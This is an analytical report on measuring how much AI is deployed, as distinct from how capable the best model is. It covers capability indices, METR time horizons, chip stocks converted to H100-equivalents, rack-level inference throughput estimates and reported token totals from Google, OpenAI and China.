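# Measuring the total amount of deployed AI cognition

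## How much AI is running and how capable the best AI is

Researchers usually track AI progress by frontier capability, which is what the best model can do. They measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Aggregate deployed AI cognition, by contrast, is the total amount of work that running AI systems do in a period, such as a day or a year. Researchers can measure it in computing operations, units of text, hours of running time, or the number of people who would do the same amount of work in that period.

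Two economies can have the same best AI model but run very different amounts of AI. If companies run 100 copies of the model in one economy and 100,000 in the other, the benchmark scores are still identical, because they measure the model's capability, not the number of copies running. If each copy settles 20 customer complaints a day, AI settles 2,000 complaints a day in the first economy and 2 million in the second. The second economy needs roughly a thousand times the hardware, and a thousand times the hours of human checking if its companies want to review the same share of the answers. Its call-centre staff may be out of work, while those in the first economy may have noticed no change.

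The best AI can also become more capable without an immediate increase in how much AI is running. When a company releases a much better model, test scores jump at once, but the world has no more chips than it had the day before. The amount of AI running may increase later or not at all.

### Tokens, operations, chips and agents

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, using a large body of data. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. A language model reads and writes in tokens, chunks of text that average about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word page is about 1,000 tokens. Images, audio and video also enter a model as tokens.

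The arithmetic a model does for each token is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. As a rule of thumb, a model needs two operations per token for every active parameter. Active parameters are the ones the model uses on a given token, and many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, had between 50 and 300 billion active parameters, which would mean 100 to 600 billion operations per token.

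The chips that do this arithmetic differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents before adding them up. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, and a chip with twice its computing power counts as two. The conversion is rough because chips can improve much more at inference than in raw operations per second, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) point out in *The Epoch Brief*.

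An AI agent is a model inside a scaffold. The scaffold is software that gives the model tools, such as a command line, and feeds the results back to it so that it can carry out a task over many steps. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes testing new models this way. An agent-hour is one agent running for an hour. Servers commonly use a single loaded model to handle many requests at once, so a "copy" in the example of the two economies means one stream of work.

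### Two measures of frontier capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, pools many benchmarks into one number. Single benchmarks go stale: once the leading models all score near 100%, nobody can tell from the results which is better. Epoch AI therefore fits a curve of this form for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

Here C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the scores of many models on overlapping sets of benchmarks, rather than setting the difficulties by hand. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a rating.

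Epoch AI set its scale arbitrarily, by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with others. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174, beating the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The highest score rose 24 points in the 15 months after GPT-5, compared with 20 points in the nearly 14 months before it.

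ECI points may not all be the same size. Epoch AI treats the scale as linear, so a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) objects that no measure of AI capability has a true unit, as temperature does, because every score tracks something related to capability and that relationship may not be linear. The objection seems right. The ECI is linear within Epoch AI's statistical model, but nothing outside the model guarantees that each additional point corresponds to the same increase in anything else. The index also inherits the flaws of its benchmarks, which developers can train for.

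The other standard measure, the 50% time horizon, has a more tangible unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the length of task that an AI completes successfully half the time, where length is the time skilled humans take. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks. For most tasks, it uses an average of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the probability of success, which falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

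A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

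METR's older tasks were too short for the models of 2026, and METR called any reading above 16 hours unreliable. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra is about one human working week and doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Epoch AI's ECI agrees fairly well with this. When the ECI launched, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. GPT-6 Astra is 19 points above GPT-5, which by that rule gives a horizon of about 32 hours.

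The growth rate of these time horizons is more certain than their absolute values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) had already estimated that the uncertainty from its choice of tasks was often a factor of two in each direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so increasing the horizon tenfold from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than increasing it tenfold again to 5 hours.

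METR's tasks are mostly tidy ones with success criteria that a program can check, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to infer economic effects. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own office work, including the two in the title, which top the ECI, and that none met the standard it sets for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that, at 80% reliability, the horizons one would expect from the models' ECI scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These multiples are shaky because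 the expected horizons are extrapolated from the ECI, not measured by METR. Their direction agrees with the other evidence, though, and a working week is best taken as the time horizon for well-specified technical tasks.

METR's definition of a task also separates capability from quantity. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people or parallel copies of an AI could divide them up. The time horizon therefore measures capability by the length of each task and leaves out how many times the task is done.

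### Four factors of the work done

One identity ties the different ways of counting quantity together:

work done = compute available × share used for inference × tokens per unit of compute × useful work per token

It is true by definition, just as a factory's output is its number of machines times the output of each. It is useful because it separates things that people often confuse.

Epoch AI has estimated every factor for OpenAI in 2025. The company had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used about 44% of them, or 480,000, for inference. Chips running inference perform far fewer operations than their rated maximum, and Epoch AI assumed between 5% and 30% of it. Inference therefore used between 2% and 13% of OpenAI's theoretical computing power, or around 10^25 operations a day. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, this is between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The useful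 work in a token can't be measured directly, so Epoch AI compared the tokens with what a person gets through in a working day. It estimated that they were equivalent to about 7 million human workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million.

The usual measures each cover a different stretch of the identity.

| Measure | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inference compute | Compute available and the share used for inference | Tokens per unit of compute; useful work per token |
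| Tokens | Compute, inference share and tokens per unit of compute, merged into one total | Useful work per token |
| Agent-hours | How long agents run | How many tokens an agent gets through in an hour; useful work per token; all AI use outside agents |
| Human-equivalent workers | All four factors, by estimate | Tasks that AI cannot do |

Agent-hours fit the identity least well. Multiplying them by the number of tokens an agent processes per hour gives the tokens that agents account for, but without that speed, an hour from a fast agent counts the same as an hour from a slow one. The number of human-equivalent workers is closest to what we want to know, but calculating it requires assuming a figure for useful work per token, which nobody has observed directly.

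The factors also change together. A larger model needs more operations for each token, and companies accept this because they expect better tokens. Suppose that in one year compute grows 2.5-fold, the share used for inference stays the same, engineers double the tokens produced per unit of compute, and models begin to use twice as many tokens for each finished task. The total number of tokens then grows fivefold but the number of finished tasks grows only 2.5-fold, so measuring tokens alone would overstate the growth in work by a factor of two.

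Capability matters mainly because it affects how much useful work a model does per token. On a task the model can't do, that amount is zero, so 100,000 copies achieve no more than 100. Run-time scaling is an exception, because more computation can increase capability when a fixed model computes for longer, or when many copies try a task and a person or program picks the best attempt.

### Stock and flow, capacity and use

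Chips are a stock, measured at a given moment, while operations, tokens and agent-hours are flows, measured per day or per year. New chips are also a flow, which adds to the stock. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The stock grows at the same rate only if additions keep up that pace for long enough.

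The number of agents is easy to confuse with the number of human-equivalent workers. The number of agents running at a given moment is a stock. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist if they run on cheap models. The number of human-equivalent workers is calculated from a flow, the amount of work done over a period. For example, 300 human-equivalent workers could represent 300 agents that run eight hours a day at human speed, 100 that run around the clock at human speed, or ten that run around the clock at ten times human speed.

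Capacity, the amount that installed chips could process, is larger than use, the amount they actually process. Some of the gap is slack, such as servers with few customers at night, and some arises because chips running inference spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. A company with 20% utilisation therefore could not necessarily process five times as much immediately. Companies can also increase their inference capacity by reassigning chips from other work. If OpenAI had moved all its chips from training and experiments to inference in 2025, its inference compute would have risen about 2.3-fold without any new chips. Capacity is the more useful measure for anticipating sudden changes, while use is better for assessing how AI has already affected jobs or the workload of the people who check it.

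### The question for a forecaster

Testing whether any of these quantities helps predict outcomes requires accounting for benchmark scores, because better models attract more users. If token totals and job losses rise together, both may result from better models, in which case the token count adds nothing to the forecast. In the example of the two economies, the models are identical, so quantity must explain the difference. The historical record contains no such clean comparison, because capability and computing supply have grown together. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has climbed almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The computing supply has multiplied over much the same period.

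The nearest thing to a natural test of whether a measure of quantity is worth having is to compare two companies, countries or years with similar scores but very different amounts of AI running, and such pairs exist. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both stood at 166 on the ECI in October 2026, but the two companies could still be running different amounts of AI. The measure is worth having if, in cases like these, it would have improved a forecast of how quickly AI moves from roughly human level to far beyond it, how much human labour it replaces, or how much effort it takes to supervise.

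## Inference compute: what the installed chips could process

Available compute is the first factor in how much work AI does. No public register lists the world's AI chips, so analysts estimate the number mainly from chip companies' accounts. The broadest public count is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of the dedicated AI processors that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold or delivered. The Nvidia numbers are the most reliable, because Nvidia publishes its revenue from these chips and has disclosed some totals. Amazon publishes much less about its Trainium chips. According to the *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, Epoch AI started from two data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic, with an estimated 1.3 million Trainium2 chips between them, and guessed that these are about half of all those deployed.

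Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Most of the estimates for particular chips could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

By the end of 2025 the five companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were running, because a delivered chip still has to be installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were in operation, and if it takes six months, about 12 million. The delay affects the estimate about as much as errors in counting the chips do. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, but the stock has grown so fast that old chips make up little of it.

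In January 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chip production* fitted a single exponential trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1. But growth slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold recently, according to Epoch AI. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

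The stock roughly tripled in 2025, so about 13 million H100-equivalents were new that year. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as high, the total sold will pass 50 million by the end of the year. Google's chips alone added 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

### Owners and users

Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But ownership doesn't reliably show who uses the chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

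OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its capacity over several years, in units of electrical power. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert these power figures into numbers of chips. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions match the mix Nvidia was selling a few months earlier. It then divides the added power by what each type of chip needs once installed in a server. An installed H100 needs about 1,450 watts. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so it needs about 830 watts per H100-equivalent.

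OpenAI's power capacity therefore tripled each year while its computing power roughly quadrupled, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents to 390,000 and then 1.74 million. The largest uncertainty is whether OpenAI's gigawatt figures cover only the computing equipment or whole buildings, including cooling. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that they cover whole buildings, which would lower the total considerably. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives a similar total of 1.64 million. The 1.1 million used earlier to estimate OpenAI's daily tokens is close to the average of its fleet sizes at the start and end of 2025.

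Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents used (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
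| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These medians add up to 6.1 million chips, which is 38% of the chips in operation if installation takes three months and about half if it takes six. Epoch AI concluded that the five companies probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest probably went to smaller language-model companies, openly available models, image, video, biology and robotics models, and the systems that choose what people see on social media. Tracking only the companies with the best models could therefore miss more than half of the AI that is running.

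This may not last, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies with 20% of the world's compute quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as chip production.

### From chips to tokens

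Dividing a chip's peak speed by the operations needed for each token greatly overestimates how many tokens it can process, because chips spend much of their time moving data. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla made a more realistic estimate in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*. They imagined that every GB200 and GB300 chip in the world at the end of 2025 was running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters and an ECI score of 152, close to GPT-5's. There were 3.4 million of these Blackwell chips, with about 40% of the world's AI computing power, and they work together in racks of 72.

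Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the rack processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results for each one in memory, in the KV cache, so that it does not have to compute them again. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, the arithmetic takes about one millisecond per user. The rack must also load the model's 500 gigabytes of parameters from memory, which takes 0.9 milliseconds, but it does this only once for all users. With 100 users, the arithmetic takes about 100 milliseconds and loading the parameters still takes about one, so arithmetic limits the speed of prefill.

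The rack then generates the answer, a stage called decode. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 steps, and the rack loads all the parameters at every step. Loading the parameters takes 868 milliseconds over the whole answer, however many users there are. Loading the users' KV caches adds about 0.5 milliseconds per user. The arithmetic takes about 0.3 milliseconds per user, so decode is limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can fetch data from memory.

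Since loading the parameters takes the same time for one user as for hundreds, operators serve many users together in a batch. They also let the idle arithmetic units start reading the next batch's prompts while the current answers are being written. The total time is then whichever is longer, all the arithmetic or all the data movement. For a batch of B users, with times in seconds:

time = max(0.0013 × B, 0.869 + 0.0005 × B)

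output tokens per second = 1,000 × B / time

One user alone would get about 1,150 tokens a second from the entire rack. With 100 users, the rack produces about 109,000 tokens a second in total, nearly 100 times as many. Total output stops rising once arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and a larger batch then only makes everyone wait longer. This happens at about 1,100 users by the rounded numbers above, or about 870 by Epoch AI's fuller calculation.

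Emberson and Sevilla also included speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small, fast model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. At a given batch size, this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. With this included, the theoretical output was a little over 600,000 tokens a second per rack and 36 billion a second for all the racks.

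Real systems fall short of this. To estimate the shortfall, Emberson and Sevilla compared their predictions with 111 measured runs of a closely related model, Kimi K2.5, from InferenceX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Their predictions matched the runs best when they assumed that chips achieve 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This reduced the estimated output of a GB200 rack to about 400,000 tokens a second.

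The final estimate was between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second for all the Blackwell chips, or between 150,000 and 7 million a month for each person on Earth. The upper figure looks optimistic. The theoretical model had overestimated throughput in the measured runs fivefold on average, but the calibration lowered the output per rack by only about a third. Emberson and Sevilla defend the smaller correction by arguing that the model's error shrinks as throughput rises. However, even the highest-throughput runs in the data used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the 20 billion figure depends on extrapolation.

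The estimate also assumes that none of these chips are used for training, so it is strictly a measure of capacity. The same hardware could process many more tokens with a smaller model, and fewer with a larger one.

### How prompt length changes the answer

Most of the 40-fold range comes from prompt length. The 20 billion applies to requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, slightly longer than the average that the model marketplace OpenRouter has reported. The 500 million applies to requests with 128,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, which are more like those an agent makes when it is well into a programming job.

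Longer prompts reduce output in several ways. The rack must read 16 times as many tokens for each answer. Arithmetic also grows with the square of the prompt's length for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Each user's KV cache is larger too, so the rack must fetch more data at each step of writing. At 25,000 tokens of input, the useful batch size has already fallen from about 870 users to 130.

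The range is much narrower if input tokens are counted too. When the chips produce 20 billion output tokens a second, they also process 160 billion input tokens, for a total of 180 billion. When they produce 500 million, they also process 64 billion, for a total of 64.5 billion. The totals differ by a factor of less than three, so a forecaster who sees a capacity in "tokens per second" needs to know whether it includes input tokens.

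The figure for long prompts may also be too pessimistic for agents. Emberson and Sevilla treated each request as new, but an agent that takes 50 steps on a task sends mostly the same text each time, so the operator can keep the KV cache for that text instead of processing it again. Elsewhere, they estimate the cost of programmers' use by assuming that 80% of the input comes from such a cache. Reuse saves arithmetic during reading, but the cache still takes up memory and the rack still has to fetch it during writing.

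### Growth that H100-equivalents miss

Emberson and Sevilla estimated that the world's arithmetic capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and its memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. The slower growth in arithmetic is the limit in the long run, so they estimated that inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and prompt length. If that continued for a year, capacity would rise from 0.5–20 billion output tokens a second to 1.7–68 billion by the end of 2026. Demand for tokens appears to be growing even faster.

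Newer work suggests that operations per second alone are a poor measure of this growth. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces an index that also accounts for chips' memory and their communication with other chips. Li applied the index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

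Nvidia's two Blackwell chips show how such a gap can arise. They perform the same number of 8-bit operations, so both count as 2.53 H100-equivalents. Yet SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports that racks of the newer GB300 delivered up to 2.83 times the throughput of GB200 racks on one large model. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the gain to memory capacity, which determines how the model can be arranged on a rack. H100-equivalents are still useful for adding up different chips at a given date, but they probably understate how fast the capacity for running agents is growing.

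### Which computation counts as deployed

Some inference produces output that is used only for training or testing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and the developer scores the attempts and adjusts the model's parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts is technically inference, with the same reading and writing stages and the same limits. But the developer keeps only the improved model, so this output counts as training rather than deployed cognition. Answers that a model produces only so that researchers can test it are not deployed cognition either.

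An AI company's own use of its models counts as deployment. If an agent at OpenAI writes the code for an experiment, it does work that a researcher would otherwise have done, even though no customer pays for it. But a company may well record the agent's computing under research, together with reinforcement learning, which makes deployment hard to measure from company accounts. This internal use may be the most important kind of deployment for forecasting how fast AI could speed up AI research.

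Recommender systems are harder to classify. Some of the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Meta's users are large transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, and they run constantly. Epoch AI reports that outside analysts thought Meta divided its AI chips about evenly between recommender systems and frontier AI work in mid-2025. Recommender systems are certainly deployed AI, but no staff would rank billions of posts by hand without them, and they do not write text or carry out tasks that a person could check one by one. For questions about jobs, supervision and takeoff, it makes sense to exclude these systems from estimates of use but count their chips toward capacity, since Meta could reassign many of those chips to language models.

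Idle chips count only towards capacity. Chips still waiting to be installed do not count towards capacity yet, and at the end of 2025 these may have amounted to between 4 and 8 million H100-equivalents.

These totals exclude phones and laptops because Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI processors. Use on personal devices should count, since a model that summarises email on a laptop is deployed too, and it can be fairly good. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier. But the total capacity of these devices would be misleading. A laptop normally serves one person, so it has to load the whole model for each token and gains no efficiency from batching, and most of the time its owner is not running a model at all.

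### The undisclosed split between training and inference

To estimate use from capacity, a forecaster needs to know what share of the chips runs inference. According to the reported figures that Epoch AI relies on, OpenAI's share was about 44% in 2025 and lower in 2024. Much of OpenAI's 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. At Anthropic, research and training took most of the 2025 compute budget, according to Epoch AI. There is no comparable figure for chips outside the leading companies.

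Companies have a commercial reason to keep private how they split computing power between inference and developing new models. Anyone who knew how much a company spent on inference could compare it with revenue to work out the profit margin, and rivals could use the remainder to see how much it was investing in new models. The split can also change within a day, since the same chips can serve customers at midday and run experiments at night.

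Even a company willing to publish its compute would have to decide what to include. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers for its own customers, which could add as much as about 25% to OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI leaves those chips out because OpenAI did not pay for them. It includes the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to serve Anthropic's models because Anthropic does pay for them, and they were roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. That half includes Gemini models running for companies and chips rented to outsiders, who may use them for training, inference or something else.

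A range of 40% to 60% for inference seems reasonable for OpenAI. Applying it to the whole world would be a guess.

### Checks from electricity and from China

Estimates of chip sales come mostly from financial data, so electricity use is a useful check on the number of chips. The International Energy Agency put the electricity use of all data centres, for AI and other uses, at about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports an estimate of over 10 gigawatts for 15 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.7 kilowatts each. OpenAI's fleet works out at about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

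If the chips in operation tripled to 16 million over 2025, the average for the year was around 10 million. Running at full power all year, they would have used between 60 and 95 terawatt-hours, or 12% to 20% of the agency's total for all data centres. That share is plausible, but the check is loose. It rules out the world having, say, ten times as many AI chips as Epoch AI estimates, because they would have needed more electricity than all data centres used. It could not reveal a 1.5-fold error or show that the count is too high.

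Surveys of data centers can provide a lower bound on installed compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of global AI compute. If those estimates are right, the true total is at least 44% of the total estimated from sales.

China is unusual in publishing an official national total. According to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026), its industry ministry reported 2,185 exaflops (10^18 operations a second) of AI computing capacity at the end of June 2026. That was 2.8 times as much as a year earlier, close to global growth.

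The ministry's total is hard to compare with Epoch AI's because the ministry doesn't state the numerical precision. Its figure equals 1.1 million H100-equivalents if it refers to 8-bit operations, or 2.2 million if it refers to 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs half as fast. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States. A tenth of Epoch AI's total would be 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and more by June, so the 16-bit reading fits better.

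The ministry also reported that computing facilities across the country were 71.4% utilised. This probably means that customers had rented or occupied that share of the capacity, in which case the figure measures how much hardware was in service, not how much work it did. The chips are very unlikely to have performed 71.4% of their maximum operations, since Epoch AI assumed only 5% to 30% for OpenAI's inference.

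## Token totals that companies and governments report

Token counts measure use more directly than chip counts do, because a company can count the tokens its servers processed instead of estimating how many they could process. Several companies and the Chinese government publish token totals. Most give a single number without saying which tokens it includes, and the choice of which tokens to include can change the number several-fold.

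### Google's two counts

Google's main series counts the tokens the company processes each month "across our surfaces", which means products such as Search and the Gemini app and, apparently, the models it runs for other companies. The totals for May come from *I/O 2026*, a speech by Google's chief executive (Pichai, 2026), and the two in between come from his remarks on the company's third-quarter results (Pichai, 2025). A quadrillion is a thousand trillion.

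| Date | Tokens a month | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion | – |
| May 2025 | about 480 trillion | 49-fold |
| July 2025 | 980 trillion | – |
| October 2025 | over 1.3 quadrillion | over 20-fold |
| May 2026 | over 3.2 quadrillion | about 7-fold |

Growth has slowed a lot. The total rose about 2.5-fold from October 2025 to May 2026, a rate of four- to fivefold a year.

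With its results in July and October 2026, Google reported a narrower count, which covers only tokens processed through its APIs, the interfaces that let customers' software send requests directly to its models. The count rose from 7 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to about 22 billion in July 2026, when Pichai (2026) reported it in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. It had reached nearly 32 billion by the third quarter's results, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. That is 46 trillion a day, about 4.6 times as many as a year earlier.

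API use equaled about a quarter of the broad total in both October 2025 and May 2026. If that ratio has held, the broad total was around 5.5 quadrillion tokens a month by October 2026.

Google doesn't break down the other three quarters of its tokens. They come to about 31,000 tokens, or 23,000 words, per day for each of the 2.5 billion people who saw AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of search results. Hardly anyone reads that much AI-written text from Google, so users probably never see most of these tokens. They could include images, video, web pages that the model reads before summarising them, and hidden reasoning, the text that many models write to work through a problem before they answer.

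The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* cites an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, used about 17 times as many tokens per request as its predecessor. The article concludes that Google's total mostly reflects computing effort, not how much people use its products. This is a stronger objection to using the total as a measure of popularity than as a measure of how much AI is running.

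Pichai said that Google's internal developer tools processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than 3 trillion a day in May. The May figure would be about 3% of the broad total, if that total includes internal use.

### China's national count

Chinese officials report average daily token calls for the whole country. The head of the National Data Administration put the figure at 100 billion in early 2024, 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and over 140 trillion in March 2026 (quoted in 陈, *我国日均词元调用量超过140万亿*, 2026). Officials put it at just over 1 trillion at the start of 2025 (Fujian government, 2026). It passed 500 trillion in June 2026, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026).

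These figures imply roughly tenfold growth in 2024, a hundredfold in 2025, 1.4-fold in the first quarter of 2026 and 3.6-fold in the second. The second-quarter jump, straight after a slower quarter, could mean that officials widened the count between March and June. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 notes in *Token正在成为AI经济学的新尺度，但我们还不会统计它* (2026) that Google's broad total in May was nearly four times its API total. If a country with a similar ratio switched from counting API calls to counting all AI products, it could report a 3.6-fold rise without any growth.

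There is no direct evidence of such a switch. The March and June figures share the same Chinese term for daily token calls. But 证券时报's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*, which took the June figure from state television, names no agency and gives no definition. In mid-July, the deputy head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, was still citing 140 trillion, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026).

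The best clue is in a monitoring report that CAICT and others published in October. June's 500 trillion tokens a day was nearly four times the December 2025 figure, according to 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026), an AI-generated news item about the report. That puts December at 125 trillion or a little more, but officials had announced 100 trillion. If CAICT recalculated December on the same basis as June, a wider scope explains a factor of about 1.25 in the fivefold increase, and growth explains the rest. Daily tokens would then have grown about 2.9-fold between March and June, if the first quarter's 40% rise also holds on the new basis. The difference between the two December figures could also be due to rounding.

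Some companies' reports are consistent with growth of that size. MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, processed 20 times as many tokens in July as in January, according to 虎嗅网. According to TechNode, Tencent's Hunyuan 3 model had 68 times as many token calls in its first week as Hunyuan 2, and agents were also increasing use because they repeatedly look up information, reread their context and call tools.

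China's hardware could have handled the load. Five hundred trillion tokens a day is 5.8 billion a second, or between 2,600 and 5,300 a second for each H100-equivalent in China's official computing capacity. Epoch AI's supply model implies that each H100-equivalent could process at least 7,500 tokens a second with a trillion-parameter model, counting both input and output. China's capacity grew only 2.8-fold in the year to June, so new chips can't explain most of a threefold rise in one quarter. Companies must have used their chips more fully, run smaller models or reused more text.

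Most of the jump looks like growth. A change of scope may have added a quarter or so, and a larger change remains possible until someone publishes the definition.

### Which tokens count

Definitions matter most for agents, because they process far more input than they produce output. Epoch AI uses 25,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens as a typical request from a coding agent. If 80% of that input comes from a cache, a company that counts everything records 26,000 tokens, one that excludes cached input records 6,000, and one that counts only output records 1,000.

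Epoch AI thinks Google's broad total very likely includes both input and output tokens. OpenRouter, a model marketplace, reports that its average request has about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens. The other main counts don't separate input from output.

| Count | Tokens a day | What it covers | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, broad total | 107 trillion (May 2026) | Google's products and probably customers' API use | Stored text, media and internal use |
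| Google, API | 46 trillion (third quarter of 2026) | Customers' direct use of Google's own models | Stored text and the split between input and output |
| OpenAI, API | 22 trillion (April 2026) | Requests through the API | How much ChatGPT would add |
| OpenRouter | over 16 trillion (August 2026) | Requests through the marketplace | Overlap with developers' own totals |
| ByteDance | 180 trillion (reported in August 2026) | Not stated | Video, and which products count |
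| China | over 500 trillion (June 2026) | Model processing nationwide | Almost everything else |

The OpenAI and ByteDance figures come from Huxiu (虎嗅网). The OpenRouter figure is calculated from Huxiu's report that one Chinese model used more than 23 trillion tokens in under a week, a fifth of OpenRouter's total.

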